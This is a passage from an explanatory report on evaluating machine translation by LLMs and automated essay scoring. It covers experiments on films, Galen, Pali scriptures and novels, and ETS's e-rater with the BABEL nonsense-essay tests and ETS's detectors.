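An experiment with newer models helps to separate finding a translation difficulty from explaining it and solving it. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the subtitles of five Soviet comedies into English with different amounts of help. Russian speakers still quote lines from these films, and the experiment used 71 famous ones, taken from polls in which a blogger had asked readers for their favourites.

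For some translations, the model had no help. For others, it received a list of the film's famous lines, either alone or with a short analysis, approved by a human expert, of why each line is difficult. In another version, the model searched the web for the famous lines and wrote its own analysis. With the most help, it received approved translations to insert. The scores below are major errors per famous line, averaged over the five films, with five minor errors counted as one major error. Lower scores are better.

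| Help for the translator | GPT-6 Sol, human evaluator | Opus 5.5, human evaluator | GPT-6 Sol, automatic evaluator | Opus 5.5, automatic evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Its own web search and analysis | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| List of famous lines | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| List and approved analysis | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Approved translations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

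The bare list shows only where to look, and it helped both models. In *Gentlemen of Fortune*, a kindergarten director playing the wolf introduces himself with a rhyming couplet. Without help, GPT-6 Sol almost always translated the couplet as accurate but unrhymed prose. When the list identified the line as famous, the model mostly rhymed it. The approved analysis helped more than the list. The human evaluator put GPT-6 Sol close to the approved translations on four of the five films.

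The analyses can give away answers too. In *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession*, a tsar's banquet has heaps of real caviar, and the joke is that a cheap Soviet vegetable spread, called "eggplant caviar" in Russian, is served beside it as a rare foreign delicacy. The approved analysis includes a warning not to call the spread "caviar", because English readers would take it for a real kind of caviar. Both models made this mistake in every translation without the warning and in none with it. The older GPT-5.2 still made it in 11 of 14 attempts with the warning. Newer models are much better at acting on such warnings.

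Models have also improved at finding the difficulties themselves. GPT-5.2 found 29 of the 71 lines by searching the web and explained 17 of them correctly. GPT-6 Sol found 53 and explained 40, and Opus 5.5 found 58 and explained 47. Scores from the automatic evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved little when models used their own analyses, but the human evaluator scored Opus 5.5 better on every film with its own analysis than without help. Opus had replaced some Russian references with ones that an English audience would recognise, such as changing the one-eyed general Kutuzov to Nelson, and the human evaluator rated these solutions higher than the automatic one did.

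One evaluator, who had also approved the analyses, gave all the human scores. She scored one translation per film and level of help, without knowing which help the model had received. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol with extended reasoning switched off, so it may be able to spot more of these problems than the table suggests. Their main result still matches that of the rules-in-the-prompt experiment, in that models gained much more from a person's account of the difficulty than from their own.

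A difficulty-estimating program like the one that picked hard texts for WMT25 ranked the famous lines no better than chance on most films. Most of the lines are short and use plain words, and nothing in the text shows that millions of people know them by heart.

### What makes the examples difficult

Two linguists labelled a sample of the Last Translation Benchmark by source of difficulty, and an LLM then extended the labelling to all 3,456 examples. An example can have several labels.

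| Level of the difficulty | Examples | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic or lexical | 3,122 | 90% |
| Pragmatic | 1,385 | 40% |
| Morphological (parts of words) | 441 | 13% |
| Orthographic (spelling and script) | 426 | 12% |
| Syntactic | 393 | 11% |
| Phonological (sound) | 151 | 4% |

A second, more detailed set of labels includes 1,082 metaphors, 986 cultural references, 946 words with several meanings and 699 difficulties with a particular variety of a language, such as classical rather than modern Telugu.

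In the first table, the label for missed shades of meaning fits nine examples in ten, but it covers any wrong choice of word, including the German *Papier*, a sheet of paper, for an academic "paper". The table therefore supports the usual explanation, that systems miss shades of meaning, less than it seems to. The pragmatic label is also broader than the term usually is in linguistics. Zouhar and colleagues apply it to meaning that depends on context and cannot be built up from the individual words, including slang such as *mon pain* and a Greek idiom for disaster, literally "Go cry, Charalambos". Those phrases have a conventional meaning that a translator can learn. The Korean seller's "grandmother" is closer to the cases Grice had in mind, since the same word would mean a relative in another conversation.

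The counts also depend on what volunteers thought to submit. Someone trying to defeat a translation program will often try an idiom from their own language, and nearly three quarters of the examples are translations into English. The mix of errors in everyday translation could therefore be quite different.

The LLM also labeled failures unrelated to nuance, attaching 223 labels for irrelevant output and 44 for refusals. Two systems lacked enough knowledge of Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, to translate a contributor's sentence meaning "What's your name?" into Arabic. One returned "Have you seen the rabbit?" and the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to translate it.

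An experiment with new target languages helps show what makes the examples difficult. An LLM adapted 100 examples into Czech, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Hebrew, rewriting the rules and the model translation. About 48% of the results passed the automatic checks, and human reviewers approved 64% of those. Examples based on idioms and cultural references usually carried over. In one example, a Hindi speaker says there is a "nineteen-twenty difference" between two bookings, meaning hardly any difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the numbers in both English and Czech because it had misunderstood the Hindi. Examples that depend on the grammar of the target language were harder to adapt. For instance, a rule about grammatical gender doesn't apply to Chinese or Farsi.

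### Ordinary texts and newer models

Contributors chose the texts because systems fail on them, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42% pass rate does not measure how often it translates ordinary text correctly. Some of the texts are more like puzzles than anything a translator would meet at work. One asks for a German version of "Thr r nl 4 lft" that also contains no vowels. The rules check only the intended difficulty, so a translation can pass and still be clumsy or wrong elsewhere.

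Scores are much higher on ordinary material. *Hy-MT3* reports that, on 5,000 samples of real-world text, two LLM judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 92.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 90.3. The judges list individual errors before they score, which should make them more careful than judges that return only a number, but they may still miss the kind of mistake that the Last Translation Benchmark collects. The largest Hy-MT3 model averaged 91.3 on the same samples, yet the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of its outputs.

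Few developers have published scores on the Last Translation Benchmark since its release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on a family of open Swiss models, gives 1.32% for the new 8-billion-parameter model and 0.66% for the new 70-billion-parameter one, against 0.77% and 1.21% for their predecessors. On 911 examples, these are 12, 6, 7 and 11 passes, too few to show whether the new models are better or worse. The Apertus scores also don't show how well the strongest systems would do, and GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon could score far above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42%.

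Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep collecting examples and to replace the systems on the site with newer ones. Contributors to the next release will then look for texts that the newer systems mistranslate, so pass rates on each new release will start low even if translation has improved a great deal. Only repeated tests on the same release can show improvement. The September examples are public, along with their rules and human translations, and Zouhar and colleagues ask developers not to train on them.

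## Translating literature and ancient texts

Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark had to search for sentences that translation systems get wrong. Ancient drug manuals, scriptures and novels are already difficult to translate, and few people are qualified to judge the translations.

### Galen's medical Greek

Galen of Pergamum, a physician of the second century CE, wrote about a tenth of the surviving Greek literature from before 350 CE. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages of about 215 words each from his work. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two recent English translations. The other ten came from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, that had no English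 translation.

Scholars often disagree about Galenic terms, so a translation can differ from a published one without being wrong. The experts on the team checked each translation against the Greek instead of a reference translation. At least two of them marked the errors without knowing which model had written the translation, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

They adapted MQM, the error-marking scheme described earlier, to count only mistakes in terminology and content, not style. A minor error counts for one point and a major error for five, as before, and a critical error counts for 25. The score is 100 minus the number of error points per 100 words of translation. One critical error in a 300-word translation lowers the score by 8.3 points, so a translation can score above 90 and still seriously mislead its reader. The experts considered any translation below 87 unreliable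 for someone who could not check the Greek. They also calculated a stricter pass rate, under which any translation with a critical error fails.

| Passages | Mean score | Critical errors | Score of 87 or more | Same, with no critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, all ten | 95.2 | 5 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Drug recipes, all ten | 79.9 | 57 | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| Drug recipes, without passages 8 and 10 | 91.4 | 17 | 79.2% | 54.2% |
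| Drug recipes, passages 8 and 10 only | 33.8 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

Two passages account for most of the difference between the books. On passage 8, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored zero, while Gemini made four and scored 65.8.

Both passages are full of rare words, which Zainaldin and colleagues defined as words that occur fewer than 50 times, if at all, in a ten-million-word collection of mostly literary Greek. Such words made up 41% of the vocabulary in passage 8 and 43% in passage 10, but no more than 24% in any other passage. Across the ten drug passages, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with the average score. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation falls to −0.71, just short of statistical significance. The data show that translation quality drops sharply when a passage has a very high share of rare words, but not that it declines steadily as the share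 rises.

Of the 57 critical errors in the drug book, 20 concerned minerals and 15 plants. Scholars haven't identified some of these substances for certain either, such as *chalkitis*, a copper compound. Others have a settled English name, such as *elelisphakos*, which is sage, and missing that word is a gap in vocabulary that has little to do with shades of meaning.

The models might have done well on *On Mixtures* because they had seen its English translations in training. Their translations of it were closer in wording to the published ones than their translations of the drug book were to one the team had made, even on passages that the experts scored about equally. But *On Mixtures* had two translations to match and the drug book only one, which inflates the difference. Memorization also cannot explain why seven of the ten drug passages averaged 93.1, since they had no English version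 to memorize.

The team also tested seven automatic measures against the experts' scores. The best, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' scores on the drug book and −0.10 on *On Mixtures*, where none of the seven measures had a significant correlation. The measures could separate terrible translations from good ones but could not rank the good ones, and some failed to identify even terrible ones. COMET, a relative of CometKiwi, gave 73.3 to the GPT-5 translation that the experts had scored zero, close to its average of 76.3 for the whole drug book. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gave 9.1 to a translation that the experts had scored 95.7.

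The experts did not score any human translations. A published translation of *On Mixtures*, marked blind under the same rules, might also lose a few points, so the 95.2 does not show that the models trail scholars on that book. The sharp drop in scores on the drug recipes is clearer evidence that models trail scholars, at least for models from 2025, because a specialist would know many of the terms they missed.

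### Pali scriptures: telling a variant from an error

Several scholars have translated the Theravada Buddhist scriptures from Pali into English in quite different styles. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) used those differences to decide which machine translations to check. It compared four LLMs' translations of 1,700 passages with English versions by three monks, Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi.

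A program turned each English version into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The average of the three human lists served as the centre. The researchers defined a machine translation's drift as its distance from that centre divided by the average distance of the human translations. A drift of 1 means that the machine translation is about as far from the centre as a typical human one. The researchers sent all 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to three other LLMs, which judged each one with access to the Pali and the human versions.

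The judges had to consider how each translation would affect a reader who had no other version. An error was major if the reader would misunderstand who did what, what the text denies or which doctrine it teaches. It was minor if a careful translator would correct the wording but the main meaning survived. Differences of style, terminology or defensible interpretation counted as valid variations.

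In one passage, the tempter Māra has failed to sway the Buddha, and his daughters promise to snare the Buddha with lust and bring him to their father. One model had them threaten Māra himself: "you will be under our control". The translation's drift was 2.48, and all three judges called it a major error. In another passage, the monk Samiddhi explains why he does not put off his religious practice until he has enjoyed life's pleasures. A model wrote that he would "beg", where the human translators had him seek or go for alms. The drift was 4.67, almost twice as high, but the judges unanimously accepted the translation because it kept every step of Samiddhi's reasoning. Drift is a ratio, so a small change of phrasing can make it large where the human translators chose similar words.

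The judges accepted 865 of the 1,203 translations, or 72%, and found minor errors in 169 and major errors in the other 169. Major errors appeared in 7.9% of translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2, and in 51.6% of those with a drift above 3.

| Translator | Translations sent to the judges | Major errors | Share of all 1,700 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 18 | 1.1% |
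| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 26 | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 116 | 6.8% |

The last column is a minimum, because the judges did not see the other 5,597 translations. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled a separate sample of 300 and found major errors in 1% to 2% of those below the threshold. At that rate, the unjudged translations would contain another 56 to 112 major errors, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate.

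On the same 300 translations, the LLM judges caught 10 of the 15 major errors the researcher found but only about half of all errors, because they often accepted minor ones as valid variations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that LLMs and people also agreed especially poorly on minor errors in other languages. The counts of major errors are therefore more reliable than those of minor ones.

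Forty-eight of Grok's major errors were omissions, which again are not failures of nuance. Mistaken doctrinal terms, Claude's largest group with ten, are closer to failures of nuance. The models were also at a disadvantage because they translated passages without the surrounding text and with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. As in the Galen study, nobody marked the human translations for errors.

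### One line of dialogue

A literary translation can be correct and still lose something important. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) reproduces an essay that gives an example from the translator Daniel Hahn. A character in a French text asks, "T'es fatigué, toi?" The obvious English version is "Are you tired?"

The French line also shows that the person addressed is male, because *fatigué* is masculine. *T'es* and *toi* are forms of *tu*, the informal "you", and the characters had spoken to each other more formally earlier in the text. French readers can tell from the change of pronoun that the characters are becoming closer, but English has only "you", so the pronoun can't show this.

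A translator has to decide whether the new intimacy matters here and, if so, how to convey it to an English reader. "You tired?" is more casual, but readers will notice the change only if the earlier dialogue was stiff. The translator could have the speaker use the man's first name for the first time, or show the change in a nearby line where it sounds natural. Each solution has a drawback. For instance, the first name is not in the French, so an annotator who counts errors could mark it as an addition, though they would accept "Are you tired?"

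### Students and professionals as judges

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested whether such verdicts depend on the judges and their instructions. They compared published human translations of 188 paragraphs with the output of nine systems, in four pairings of English, German and Chinese. The table shows how often each evaluation method put the human translation ahead of the leading systems, including GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate.

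| Judges and method | Human translation ahead |
|---|---|
| Students, marking errors with MQM | 42.7% |
| Students, rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students, picking the best and worst version | 82.1% |
| Professional translators, rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, marking errors, with literary examples | 9.6% |

Students and professionals who used the same scale differed by more than 50 points. Expertise explains only part of this gap, because the same students favoured the human version almost twice as often when they had to pick the best one. Error counts miss much of what separates good translations. The students found no errors in about a sixth of GPT-4o's translations, though many of these still had weaker wording or style than the human version. The professionals also objected to counting errors, because translators sometimes leave something out or change a meaning slightly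 on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues call the students' verdicts inadequate because the researchers assume that experienced translators outperform machines. That is reasonable for published books, but they cannot then use the 94.4% to prove the assumption. The professionals also rated only a sample of the passages, in three of the four language pairs. Still, both groups ranked the human translations first and GPT-4o second on average. The gap was 1.8 points on the seven-point scale in the professionals' ratings and only 0.4 in the students'.

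### Fifteen published novels

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI translations on people who read novels for pleasure. The study used 15 novels, five each in French, Polish and Japanese, whose professional English translations had appeared in 2025 or 2026. Two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.4, translated the opening of each book, about 8,000 words in English. The agents wrote style notes, translated in sections, then reviewed and revised the drafts.

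Fifteen avid readers each read both translations of two openings without knowing which was which. In 19 of the 30 comparisons they preferred to continue reading the human translation, a majority that could be due to chance. At least a day later they compared the same texts side by side in sections of about 300 words, and chose the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements (68%), a significant difference.

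Readers highlighted 101 words of poor phrasing per thousand in the machine translations and 43 in the human ones. In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, for example, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience", while Bill Johnson wrote that the legs "won't do what they're told to". The machine's version is understandable but makes the reader pause. Readers still found much of the machine's prose acceptable, and it won 4% of the judgements on one novel and 88% on another, *Hooked*.

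The readers could barely tell which translation came from a machine, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they liked better was the human one. They may have taken good writing as a sign of a human translator, or preferred a text because they believed a person had written it. They also saw only the English, so they could have missed a fluent mistranslation.

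All the automatic measures scored the machine higher than the professionals, including one designed for literature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had warned in *LiTransProQA* that existing measures overrate machine translations, and built a new one in which an LLM answers a list of questions about the translation. It gave the machine 0.996 and the professionals 0.920. But the AI agents had used a modified version of the same questions to review their drafts, so a near-perfect score was expected.

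Machines may also translate better into English than into other languages. In a small follow-up with two books and five readers, the readers preferred the human translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese in 103 of 111 judgements. For example, where the Polish translator wrote *nekrolog*, "obituary", the machine produced a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles".

*Workflow matters* reported better results for machines. In blind evaluations of Chinese fiction translated into English, experts often preferred the output of two systems of cooperating LLM agents to professional translations, especially for fluency. The system with the better style sometimes added material that was not in the Chinese. Preferences varied so much between novels in the experiment by Ferstler and colleagues that a study could favour either machines or humans depending on its books and translators. Overall,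 the evidence from 2026 still favours professional translators.

### Why literature looked easy at WMT25

The literary texts at WMT25 were amateur fiction that nobody had selected for difficulty, so their high scores do not necessarily contradict the professional translators. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* describes them as two documents of roughly 5,000 words each, which is too little to represent fiction. An amateur story may also contain few of the choices that make a novel hard to translate.

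Inexperienced judges cannot be the whole explanation, because the very high English–Estonian scores came from translators, though they may not have been literary translators. The task probably mattered more. Annotators who start by marking errors have little reason to take points off "Are you tired?". A high score under that method means that they found few mistakes, and a professional could still think that a good human translation would be much better.

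## Nonsense essays that scored well on e-rater

Counting errors misses much of what readers value in a novel, and automated essay scoring has a similar problem. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind the GRE for applicants to graduate school and the TOEFL for learners of English, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. E-rater combines about a dozen measurements of an essay in a formula and is not an LLM. ETS acknowledges in *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* that it "doesn't have the ability to read". On ordinary essays, e-rater agrees with trained raters about as well as they agree with one another, but it has also given top marks to nonsense essays.

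### How e-rater scores an essay

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes ten measurements. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (spelling and punctuation) and style. To find grammar errors, the software looks for pairs of neighbouring words that appear much less often than expected in a large collection of edited text.

Another program labels the essay's parts, such as thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organisation measure compares these parts with those of a standard five-paragraph essay, and the development measure is the parts' average length. Two more measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same topic at each mark from 1 to 6.

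E-rater puts these measurements on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The weights usually come from regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that bring the totals closest to the marks human raters gave a set of essays. E-rater then adjusts the total so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

Organisation and development carry the largest weights. Together they come close to measuring an essay's length, because organisation reflects the number of parts and development their average length. The two topic measures make up about 15% of the total weight, and leaving them out barely changes how well e-rater agrees with human raters. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that, on one type of GRE essay, e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with a human rater's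 when it used the topic's vocabulary and 0.79 when it ignored the topic. The correlation between two human raters was only 0.74.

Such a formula works because a student who can produce 600 correct and varied words in half an hour can usually make an argument too. ETS's researchers concluded from the topic experiment that the human raters had paid little attention to content. But the link between fluency and argument holds only while writers aim to write well. Les Perelman, who directed writing programs at MIT and is a persistent critic of e-rater, compares the measurements to a wall of books in a house. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

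### Quadratic weighted kappa, worked by hand

Testing companies used to report how often two raters gave the same mark or came within one point of each other. Powers, in *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, recommended adding a kappa statistic, because some of those matches would happen by chance. The version most common in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which appeared earlier in the image-grading example:

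QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

O is the number of essays that received a particular pair of marks, and E is the number that would receive it if the two raters' marks were unrelated. The weight w is the squared difference between the marks, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose a human rater marks 20 essays from 1 to 3. A crude rule gives a 1 to essays under 200 words, a 2 to those under 400 and a 3 to the rest, then takes off a point for very bad spelling. The table shows how many essays received each pair of marks, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

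| Human mark | Rule gives 1 | Rule gives 2 | Rule gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (1.8) | 1 (2.4) | 0 (1.8) | 6 |
| 2 | 1 (2.4) | 5 (3.2) | 2 (2.4) | 8 |
| 3 | 0 (1.8) | 2 (2.4) | 4 (1.8) | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The human gave six essays a 1 and the rule gave eight essays a 2, so chance alone would produce that pair 6 × 8 / 20 = 2.4 times. The human and the rule disagree by one point on six essays and never by more, so the observed sum of squared differences is 6. The expected sum is 24, with 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 from the four cells one point apart and 2 × 1.8 × 4 = 14.4 from the two cells two points apart. QWK is therefore 1 − 6/24, or 0.75.

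ETS recommends using an automated score only if its QWK with human scores is at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The crude rule meets the 0.70 threshold without using any information about what the essays mean.

A 900-word essay of pure nonsense, which the human marks 1 and the rule marks 3, lowers QWK to 0.62 when it is one of 21 essays. When it is one of 2,001 essays with the same proportions, it lowers QWK only from 0.750 to 0.749. A high QWK on ordinary essays is therefore no evidence that a scorer can handle unusual ones.

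### Agreement and validity

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case writing ability. Attali and Burstein, who worked for ETS, noted that scoring essays by length alone can match human raters almost as well as a second human does, but that such a system is clearly not valid.

They preferred to check scores against other evidence of the same ability. In one such study, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and handed in writing from their college courses. Trained raters marked the coursework, and their marks correlated at 0.24 with e-rater's scores on the GRE essays, 0.31 with one human rater's scores and 0.38 with the combined scores of two. Combining e-rater's scores with one human rater's gave 0.33. Scores from a later version of e-rater were generally more closely related than human scores to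 students' grades and their results on other parts of the GRE.

E-rater therefore measures something related to academic ability. But these studies, like the agreement figures, are based on essays by people who were trying to write well, so they don't show how e-rater scores nonsense.

### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes an early ETS experiment to find weaknesses in e-rater. The 27 participants, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked and wrote essays that they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the essays for comparison.

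According to Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater gave higher scores than the readers did to 26 of the 30 essays meant to be overrated. In 20 of them the gap was at least one point on the six-point scale. Writers who wanted a low score succeeded with only 10 of 24 essays. Across all 63 essays, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's scores correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs.

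Repetition was the most effective way to get an undeservedly high score from e-rater. Some writers repeated the same paragraphs several times, or reworded the first sentence and shuffled the rest. Rambling, illogical essays also scored too high if they had relevant words and complex sentences. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to human raters. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone on an important test.

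### BABEL

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, a program that takes one to three keywords and returns about 500 words of meaningless prose. A typical sentence reads, "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." They finished the program in four weeks, meeting once a week.

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater alone sets the score. He made many of them longer by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. Sixteen essays received the top score of 6, and none scored below 4. Fourteen of those sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

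ETS's researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real test topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none set off its existing warnings. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3. But it still gave a 5 to almost all the nonsense essays written for one task, probably from the TOEFL, in which test takers summarise and compare two sources.

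The words in BABEL essays were so rare that the essays' vocabulary scores did not overlap with those of genuine essays. E-rater's formula gave more credit for rarer words, though a human reader would take such extreme scores as a sign that something was wrong.

Subtler tricks have had mixed results. In a 2014 study by other ETS researchers, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Another 2014 study tested programs that mark short answers, not essays. It made answers longer or added words from the question and general academic vocabulary. Some of these changes had a large effect on scores, but the size of the effect varied greatly between programs.

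Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that pure BABEL output is in some ways easier to detect than nonsense mixed with reasonable writing. They also doubt that a small amount of nonsense would raise scores as much. They tested only essays that were nonsense throughout.

### ETS's reply

Cahill and colleagues built a detector from the measurements e-rater uses for scoring. They trained it on BABEL essays and on genuine essays with similar e-rater scores, and it then correctly classified all 41,260 new essays.

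In a check for false alarms, the detector was run on 434,656 essays from real tests. The paper's abstract gives 76 flagged essays, but its table adds up to 90. Either way, human raters had given all but one of them the lowest mark or judged them unscorable, so the detector rarely flagged a competent writer. A flagged essay goes to a human rater on a real test, but it can receive a zero on a practice site with no human raters.

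The team also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of important words in an essay. A text about snow will usually mention cold or winter, while BABEL essays jump between unrelated ideas. The measure separated nonsense from genuine essays well on four of the five tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the summary task.

ETS's second defence is that a human also reads the essay. ETS's researchers agreed in the GRE collection that clever nonsense can fool e-rater, but wrote that critics who raise this assume no human takes part in the scoring. Under the GRE rule in that 2014 collection, a human rater scored each essay first. If e-rater's score was within half a point, the human score stood. If not, a second human scored the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. A BABEL essay would have received a very low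 score from the first human and a high one from e-rater, so a second human would have scored it.

The third part of the reply is that students are unlikely to write such incoherent text in a real test, as Cahill and colleagues say. The tiny number of flagged essays supports this.

Perelman agrees that no student could use BABEL in an exam, so he calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He built BABEL to expose what e-rater rewards. Students can still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he argues that test-preparation companies teach them to.

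In ETS's own data, e-rater's scores for test takers in China on one type of GRE essay were up to 0.6 standard deviations higher than human scores. ETS's researchers suggested coaching schools as a possible cause, because students there memorise long passages to reproduce in the test. A human rater may notice that such a passage does not quite fit the question, while e-rater rewards its good grammar and structure. The researchers also found that e-rater penalises language errors too little and gives too much weight to length, so memorisation may explain only part of the gap. On the other type of essay, e-rater scored African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than humans did.

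These differences were one reason ETS chose the rule that kept e-rater's number out of the final score, although Perelman writes that ETS apparently never addressed them. The ETS web page that Perelman quoted in 2020 describes a different rule, under which the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. That rule would still catch BABEL essays, since the two scores would be far apart, but it would not correct a small advantage from padding or memorised text.

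### What ETS's tests use now

E-rater is still part of the GRE. In *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, ETS tells test takers that their essays receive an e-rater score but does not explain how it affects the result.

The TOEFL now relies less on human scoring. Traditionally, both a human and a machine scored every response, according to the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources. Since the test changed in January 2026, ETS's AI engine has scored the writing section (ETS, *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements*, 2026). Human raters check the engine's work and supply the scores used to train it. According to the test's technical manual, quoted by TOEFL Resources (2025), humans score a response when the engine "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty" and regularly review a random sample of the others.

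Australia planned to introduce automated scoring for the writing part of its national school tests by 2020, but postponed it indefinitely after public criticism, including from Perelman.

The BABEL results come from e-rater versions of 2014 and 2016, so they do not show how the new TOEFL engine would score the same essays. ETS has also had years to improve its detectors, and obvious gibberish would probably reach a human. But a human no longer reads every TOEFL essay. The engine might not flag a fluent, memorised answer that only loosely fits the question, and a human would then see it only if it fell into the random sample.

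## Language models as essay raters

E-rater adds up measurements of an essay, whereas an LLM takes the whole essay and plain-language instructions as input and can comment on the argument as well as the grammar. It is hard to establish whether an LLM's marks reflect the argument, and most researchers have instead measured how closely those marks match human raters' marks.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

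The simpler method is to describe the task in a prompt. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) told each model that it was an expert essay rater and gave it an essay and the official rubric, which describes the writing expected at each mark from 1 to 6. The model had to return a whole-number mark and a one-sentence reason. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the prompt contains no scored examples. In few-shot scoring, the prompt also includes a few essays with their human marks.

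Fine-tuning a model for essay scoring means training it further on essays that people have already scored, so that its marks come closer to theirs. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. Each training example contained the rubric, the topic, the essay and the human mark, but no reasons for the mark, so the model could learn which marks raters give without learning why.

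Gayed then ran the model on 12,100 other TOEFL essays, on eight topics not used in training. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay. The model chose the same band as the human raters for 77.8% of the essays, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.702. In an earlier study of the same essays, GPT-3 reached a QWK of only 0.388 with a prompt and no fine-tuning. Gemma 3 is newer than GPT-3, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference. But in another experiment that Gayed reviews, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the more capable GPT-4 without fine-tuning.

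### Agreement in 65 studies

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (December 2025) reviewed 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. They started with 248 distinct records, excluded 142 based on their abstracts and read the other 106 in full. They then excluded another 41, mostly because these gave no figures for agreement between an LLM and human raters.

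QWK values were available for 38 studies and ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many values fell short of ETS's minimum of 0.70. Results also varied widely within studies. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. Some researchers published only their best result and others an average, so Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall figure. Most of the evidence concerns English essays (53 studies) and models that are now old, such as GPT-4 (32 studies) and GPT-3.5 (22 studies).

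Agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays, and on standard public collections rather than small sets of classroom essays. Li and colleagues observed these tendencies but did not present them as tested effects, and later experiments show exceptions. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that a full rubric raised the agreement of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 0.533 to 0.601 when the model gave each essay one overall mark, but lowered agreement from 0.321 to 0.235 when the model marked English learners' essays on six separate traits. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, added two scored essays to their prompts and saw modest gains on some models and essays but not on others.

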